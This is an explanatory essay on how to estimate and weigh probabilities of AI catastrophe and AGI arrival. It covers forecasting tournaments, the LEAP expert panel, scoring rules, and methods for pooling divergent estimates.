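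Reference classes are more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. In 2021 Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared AGI with other ambitious goals that scientists have seriously pursued. He favoured giving such goals at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years of trying, which in his model implied at least 1% for AGI by 2036 and 7% by 2100. He also tried other reference classes and ways of measuring effort. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives his central estimate for 2036 as 8%. These figures cover only the arrival of AGI, and anyone using them today has to adjust for several years of rapid progress.

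### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy is weak grounds for trusting a probability that nobody can otherwise justify. They say that a brilliant election forecaster who suddenly announced an alien landing would persuade nobody. They add that even a long record is little help in judging whether someone exaggerates tail risks, which are unlikely outcomes with very large consequences.

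Forecasters commonly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.09 (0.3²) and a log score of about −0.36 (ln 0.7).

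Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They differ on only one question in a hundred, so F's average advantage per question is tiny. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, on the log score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, on the Brier score.

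In their version, F and G answer different questions, so luck easily hides F's advantage. One may get easier questions, and a single surprise changes a score far more than G's habit does. They calculate that to have a 95% chance of beating G, F would need on the order of a hundred million questions on the log score and a trillion on the Brier score. Including the constant factors they leave out would raise the first figure to about two billion.

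Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, as in a tournament. Most of the luck then cancels out, because they get identical scores whenever the true probability is 1% or more. The variance of the gap between them, which measures how much it jumps from question to question, is only about ε²/4 for the log score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be about

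1.64² × variance ÷ (average advantage)²

This works out at about 11/ε² for the log score and 8/ε² for the Brier score:

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| Same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

Both results are roughly 10⁵. Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About five of those events should happen, but G's forecasts imply that ten will. No real panel answers nearly that many questions, which would take one person about 40 years at ten every working day.

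Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty, though, when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. If F and G answered only questions about events less likely than 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough to detect it. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts look too high, because accurate forecasts would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of that result. A similar test of 1-in-10,000 forecasts would take about 30,000 events. Even then, someone who is good at estimating the risk of dam failures may be bad at estimating the risk from superintelligence.

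They also think the scores encourage high guesses. A forecaster who says 0% gets an infinitely bad log score if the event happens, so they suggest that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the range. But as they explain in a footnote, the best answer is the mean. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% should say about 1%, although the middle figure is 0.1%. This doesn't exaggerate the risk, because the one-in-three chance that it is 3% already contributes 1%.

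Their argument that the forecasters may be biased is more convincing. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. These are reasons to discount such estimates, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why people use numbers anyway

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, and that numbers help them find out where they disagree. She worked at Metaculus at the time but was giving her own views. In her example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened.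 The second already expects such an attack and would barely change their risk estimate.

Hickman's example also shows, apparently by accident, that using numbers makes inconsistencies easier to find. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk, already makes one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's original total. So at least one of the three figures has to change. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the person had only said "negligible", though three consistent figures could still all be wrong.

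Her other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 Metaculus's forecasters gave it a 34% chance of happening before 2023, and by 11 February 2022 they had raised this to about 70%, while some news outlets were still publishing articles saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports forecasting in general, but it is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasters can predict geopolitical events. Wars have many precedents, and the question had an answer within weeks.

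Alexander defends probabilities for unique events more generally. If a space agency's experts think a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is unlikely, the agency might plan differently depending on whether they mean 5% or 25%. He also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, because events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. He argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. For example, 50% is a reasonable probability of heads both for a coin known to be fair and for one that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way.

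Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with such probabilities. Samotsvety's record is impressive because people can check it, but nobody has a comparable record on human extinction. Policymakers also need to know that new evidence can change two equal probabilities by different amounts. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After one head, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin but 100% for the trick coin, so only the trick coin is worth investigating before placing a large bet. A government given an estimate of 10% should therefore also ask what it is based on and how easily new evidence could change it.

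Readers should also ask what precautions the estimate assumes. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no baseline without precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. The commenter concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless, but a forecaster could give one figure that assumes current safety work and another that assumes a proposed law is in force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more moderate view that a single probability can be informative if its deadline, evidence, definition of the outcome, and assumptions about how people use AI are clear.

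Another common reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a precaution costs €10 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government would pay up to €100 trillion to be certain of avoiding that catastrophe. On a simple expected-value calculation, the precaution is worth its price if the risk is above 0.1% (10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 100 trillion)). A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

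Vaden Masrani rejects this way of thinking about decisions. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he recommends proposing several options, criticising them and choosing the one that best survives the criticism. A government could reject a precaution this way without any official having a probability in mind. Its critics could still work out how low the risk would have to be for the decision to make financial sense, and ask officials why they think it is that low. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the risk, which depends on the other figures used. It doesn't apply if the government rejected the precaution because it violated people's rights.

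Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations involve a judgement of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they advise governments to cautiously promote competition and open AI models, although they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The advice makes sense only if they think the danger is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. They also came close to giving a number when Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of AI doom as optimistic. They wrote that the estimate was about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

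### Who has to prove their case

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why estimates might be too high and deliberately leave out why they might be too low. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, and that these people rely on high estimates. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) develops the idea, arguing that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, falls on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing certain models, imposed by emergency order, would meet all three conditions.

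This is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may use force, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is. A court that acquits someone for lack of evidence hasn't shown that the person is innocent. Likewise, weak evidence for a high estimate could be reason enough to reject a proposed ban, but it wouldn't show that the risk is negligible.

Others choose different defaults. Huw Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set aside the risk of extinction. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's study puts it on the worried group, because that group predicts a break with all of history. The worried group could answer that humans have never lived alongside anything more intelligent than themselves, so predicting that they would survive this also goes beyond the historical record. If the evidence is too weak to change anyone's estimate much, the choice of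 default largely determines the conclusion.

Leaving AI companies alone isn't a neutral choice either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But people who never agreed to bear the risk can reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a ban would certainly take away some freedom, while the danger is speculative. That is a fair reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a rule that companies must report accidents, but we still have to judge how speculative the danger is.

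They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, for example by leaving the world dependent on a few companies. Another commenter on their 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The commenter accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

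The dispute over whether a probability can be justified matters less for precautions that require little sacrifice. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell needs only a rough lower bound on the probability, such as his 1%, to argue for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor reject even rough numbers as a basis for policy, but they too want governments to fund research on AI risks, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems.

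## Judging whose forecasts to trust

Two natural sources for a probability are the people who know the subject best and the people who have predicted other events most accurately. In 2022 researchers brought both groups together, and the two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

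The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the experts were meant to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, so that together they would arrive at good shared estimates.

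The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for long-range forecasts. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had pointed out that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that short-range questions that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and could check those predictions immediately.

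The median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

People within each group disagreed even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less for 2100, and another quarter gave 12% or more, which is 48 times as high. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, so each quarter was about seven people. Inviting a few different people could have changed these figures a lot. Among the 88 superforecasters, at least a tenth gave less than 0.00002%, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

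So the choice between the two groups matters less than it first appears. Giving the experts' median three-quarters of the weight and the superforecasters' a quarter produces 2.3%, and reversing the weights produces 1.0%. Choosing one AI expert over another can easily change the estimate more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind. They find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing the evidence neutrally. It is easier to explain if people were looking for support for their existing beliefs, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

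But neutral people can also disagree, even after accepting the same argument, if they started from different assumptions about how often the world changes drastically. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38%, and both hear an argument that they think doubles the odds. They move to 5.8% and 0.76%, and the gap between them is still almost eightfold.

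Karger and colleagues have two more pieces of evidence for their explanation. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI far surpasses people would forecast the same way. The most worried people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This is stronger evidence, because they could have learned what the others thought by listening, and people who talk mostly to those who agree with them tend to make this mistake.

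### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
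|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts' probabilities for the four results were about two to four times as high. Better language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and one typical result favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were unrelated.

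In other fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So AI experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters partly because experts expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly.

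Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle student in a class of 100 and the third from the bottom.

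Yet individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even these medians did not clearly beat extending the trend. Readers should therefore want a good reason before replacing the trend with one famous person's opinion.

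### Why accuracy can't settle the dispute about extinction

Forecasters' accuracy on questions that already have answers gives readers little help in choosing between their forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Accurate forecasters were about as divided as inaccurate ones, so giving them extra weight barely changes the overall estimate. If the most accurate quarter of participants had put the risk at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter at 10%, readers would have had a good reason to move towards 0.1%.

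Some participants may be much better than others at judging the risk of extinction, but the results so far don't show which ones. The test had only thirty-eight questions, so luck could have hidden a weak relationship. Even if the relationship had been clear, skill at forecasting benchmark scores might not carry over to forecasting whether people can control superintelligence.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% ÷ 91%), since both groups thought this outcome more likely. A few uneventful years would therefore give little reason to trust the superforecasters more.

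### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are old as well as hard to check. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. Its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), aims to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The panel also includes industry leaders, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 people representing the American public, though many of those 1,400 were keen participants in earlier studies. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a real change of mind from noise.

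*Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts in the 2025 baseline expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. Besides the misreported question about the panel's votes, the baseline included one that used a scale devised by Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

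The Forecasting Research Institute asked this question again in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and hardly changed for the public. Experts and superforecasters moved closer together, mostly because superforecasters now expect a higher level. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters' answers were almost the same.

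Superforecasters and experts also agree about AGI. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are about 20% and 60%.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had given only a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The people and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough. But the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction came from a group that mostly didn't expect AGI by mid-century, and anyone who quotes it today should allow for that.

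In Wave 9 (May and June 2026), the panel considered catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

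| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't show that experts have become more worried since 2022, because killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone. The 10% also applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and treats every other future as slow, gets an overall estimate of 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

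Superforecasters sometimes rate AI risks higher than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Forecasters can agree that AI will cause serious accidents and attacks but disagree about whether one of them could kill hundreds of millions of people. Some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws before one that large could happen.

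Wave 10, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. So the typical expert expects the rapid scenario to bring both longer lives and a greater chance of mass death. Quoting only one of these waves gives a misleading picture of what the panel thinks.

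### What a conditional forecast leaves open

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between 2% and 10% as a fivefold increase in risk. The experts were asked how likely a catastrophe is in a world where AI progress is rapid, and such a world may differ from a slow one in other ways. Slowing AI down therefore might not cut the risk by four-fifths.

Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to race recklessly or to cooperate. A race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and cooperation a 2% risk, however fast AI improves. Nine out of ten races produce rapid progress, but only one out of ten cooperative worlds does. The two conditional forecasts are then:

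risk if progress is rapid = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

risk if progress is slow = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

In this example, the risk is more than three times as high when progress is rapid, but speed causes none of it. A law that slowed AI without making the race less reckless would therefore not reduce the risk. In other cases, speed could increase risk by more than the forecasts suggest, for example if rapid progress mostly happens in worlds where safety research is also going well.

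In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel both argued that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. That is a good reason to think speed adds some risk, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between 2% and 10% comes from speed.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) gives the example of a bad economy that helps the opposition win an election and then continues after the vote. A forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins therefore doesn't mean that the opposition would damage it. One remedy is to ask for many narrower forecasts that hold other conditions fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote. To test how well AI systems make causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old save, change one thing and see what happens.

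### How each group may be biased

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, the median of 59 estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 25%, many times higher than in the tournament. These specialists have thought about the question more than almost anyone else, but most of them held their view before they joined the field, so the number of them who hold it is little evidence that it is right.

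Many sceptics are missing from the averages because they won't give a number. Yann LeCun has declined to give one, though he has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, gives a more general reason in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. Famous experts have little to gain from precise forecasts, because at best they tie with less famous people and at worst they lose status. They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Published estimates therefore probably overrepresent people who are worried enough to give a number.

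Superforecasters were also selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, where the best method is usually to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly. People who expect little change tend to do well on such questions. The method works badly if AI is about to do something without precedent, and a forecaster could have an excellent record without ever having faced such a case.

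Forecasts of AI progress seem to have been too low, including those by experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a coding benchmark on which a model reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be an unusual field in which big theories, such as the theory that larger models keep getting better, predict more accurately than past frequencies. Others reply that AI's abilities rise together, so forecasters may have made one large mistake since 2022 rather than many separate ones, and their next forecasts won't necessarily be too low.

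In 2025 the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters went by how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Forecasts for most of that year's other benchmarks were close, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the combined forecast as about right on benchmarks. The same forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. So it would be a mistake to make every predicted date earlier on the assumption that forecasters always underestimate AI.

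Groupthink can affect any group whose members read the same blogs or work in the same offices. One remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's reasons and answer again. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies about AI. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but it doesn't help if everyone invited shares the same assumptions.

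Financial interests can bias forecasters in every group. People at AI companies, for example, often own shares in them, and a forecast of imminent AGI can attract investors. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as what an unreleased model can do. It makes sense to trust their reports about existing systems more than their predictions about the world in ten years, because they have the same financial interest in both but their inside knowledge helps much less with the predictions.

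Good Judgment makes money by selling superforecasters' forecasts, and it has argued against claims that AI can now replace them. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on its ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replied that many of those superforecasters didn't think this would mean much, because the test favours questions with plenty of data.

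### AI systems as forecasters

AI might seem to be a neutral judge in this dispute because it has no career or salary, and it is good enough at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and that the AI systems had answered different questions from the humans. The institute had listed the old scores among its caveats.

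A live contest at Metaculus avoids this objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be luck. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September, against hundreds of entrants. Good Judgment had a commercial reason to object. Its objection was still fair, but the newer results mostly resolve it.

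These successes don't carry over to forecasts about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. The institute's experts also said that an AI forecaster told to assume a fast timetable simply raises all its estimates about AI, without working out what that timetable would imply. AI systems have no more of a track record in forecasting extinction than people do.

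### How much weight to give each forecaster

The right weights depend on the question:

| Question | Where to start | How to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI score on a particular test next year? | The recent trend | Move towards the median of a mixed group. Give experts and superforecasters about equal weight, since the experts' lead from 2022 has mostly gone. |
| Will a government pass a certain law within a year? | Superforecasters and the best AI forecasters, equally | Let specialists correct the facts, but not replace the estimate. |
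| How quickly will hospitals or factories adopt AI? | Past rates of adoption in that industry | Listen to people who work there, and discount the enthusiasm of those who build the technology. |
| When will AGI arrive? | The medians and quartiles of a broad panel | Give AI experts and superforecasters equal weight, and keep the whole range from 2039 to 2065 in view. |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | No group's median | Use the estimates to find the disagreements, then judge the arguments. |

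For the first four questions, a group's median deserves more weight than any one member's forecast. The exception is a member with relevant information that the others lack, such as an engineer who has tested an unreleased model. Once that information is public, the engineer's forecast should get the same weight as any other member's.

Readers can check an AI safety specialist's explanation of how an AI could escape human control, or a superforecaster's explanation of why such an AI would probably fail, whatever probability of extinction each one gives. Ten more people repeating either argument without adding to it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

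## Describing the range without hiding disagreement

Even if no group's median settles the chance of extinction, an adviser may still have to tell a minister or a company board what forecasters believe. In the 2024 study, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. The adviser could pool these estimates into one number, describe how much evidence and ignorance lie behind each, or set out scenarios without probabilities. If they pool the estimates, the choice of pooling rule alone can change the result by a factor of six.

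### Pooling two estimates into one

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by how many there are. The median is the middle estimate once they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Each probability p becomes odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. You then multiply the odds, take the square root (the nth root for n estimates) and turn the result back into a probability:

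√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The mean of the same two estimates is about 10%. So is the median, but only because there are just two of them. The table shows what happens with more people:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20%, one of 0.12% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Five of 20%, six of 0.12% | 9.2% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Six of 20%, five of 0.12% | 11.0% | 20% | 2.2% |
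| 20%, 0.12% and one in a billion | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0.007% |

When a group splits into two camps, the median is a poor summary. In a group of eleven, one person changing sides can move the median from 0.12% to 20%, and neither figure shows that the other camp exists.

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the forecasters is right but doesn't know which. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One gives it a 20% chance of collapsing, the other gives it 0.12%, and you trust them equally. Your estimate should be about 10%. The optimist's exact figure hardly matters, because replacing 0.12% with one in a billion only lowers the mean from 10.06% to 10%.

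The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the forecasters have all read the same evidence, and each is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. It also gives the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after everyone updates on the same new evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose both groups learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives about 3.4% either way, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 18.3% if they are pooled before the update and 16.8% if they are pooled after it.

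The drawback is that one very confident forecaster can dominate the result. In the last row of the table, a forecaster who says one in a billion lowers the pooled figure from 1.7% to 0.007%, and anyone who says exactly 0% would lower it to zero. This matters for AI because some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave estimates very close to zero. Few arguments about superintelligence are reliable enough to justify an estimate of one in a billion, so the mean is usually the better guide to how much precaution to take.

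None of these pooling rules shows how much people disagree. Two forecasts of 10% have the same mean as one of 20% and one of practically zero. A briefing that uses a pooled figure should therefore name the rule and print the separate estimates beside the figure.

### When the average is far from the typical value

The gap between pooling rules widens when a forecast multiplies several uncertain steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, the health economist Bates uses this gap to argue that the risk from AI is probably much lower than most people who worry about it think. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk about six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Joe Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that somebody builds AGI. The average answers ranged from 97.2% for strong incentives to build and use AGI to 57.0% for the AI going on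 to disempower roughly all of humanity. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

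The results bunch at the low end because one low answer pulls down the whole product and no high answer can pull it back up. Multiplying by 100% only leaves the product where it was. A simpler case shows the effect. Suppose there are three steps, and for each step half of the respondents say 90% and half say 10%:

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing them | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 90% | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
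| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Three of 10% | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but seven draws out of eight give less than that, and the geometric mean of odds is only 3.2%.

The random draws do not lower the mean, however. Multiplying the three average answers (50% each) also gives 12.5%. In Bates's simulations, the simple average stayed at roughly 15%, close to the contest organisers' estimate. The fall to 1.6% comes from summarising the results with a different rule, which is wrong for most decisions. If the risks of death in the table were spread among eight rooms in the same proportions and you had to enter one at random, your chance of dying would be 12.5%, even though most of the rooms would be much safer than that.

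Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen any alien civilisations. An average can mislead there because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would still be unsurprising. With AI, however, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of the event people care about.

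Because the computer draws each step separately, it also treats linked answers as independent, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose that in the three-step example, half the people say 90% at every step and the other half always say 10%. Half of the results are then 72.9% and half are 0.1%, so the mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to such links. The result also depends on a single chain of steps, which leaves out the possibility that people contain one dangerous AI and then fail to contain the next.

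Bates is right that the spread of results is more useful than any average of them. A government might prepare differently for a risk that is almost certainly 15% than for one that is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, and in the second case it would gain more from finding out whether the risk is low or high. Estimating each step separately also shows where to investigate. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least partly expert gave an average probability of 75.9% to the AI disempowering humanity, almost 19 points above the average for all 42, and no other step had a gap half as large. Bates also takes a 1.6% risk seriously, comparing it to a doctor warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death.

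### Recording evidence and ignorance separately

Someone who gives a probability of 25% may have studied the question closely or may know almost nothing about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to record which it is. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. His method comes from a branch of mathematics that statisticians developed for combining unreliable evidence.

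Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1 in 3, because one of the three faces you have seen has one. But you know of only one star among six faces, so your evidence supports a star only to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen faces might also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the faces you haven't seen. Once you have seen all six, Belief and Plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

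Applied to AI, the method describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to one. C is how certain the expert is that there will be a catastrophe, N is how certain the expert is that there won't be, and I is ignorance. For the die, with a star in place of the catastrophe, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The other quantities follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

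Two experts can then have the same probability for very different reasons:

| C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
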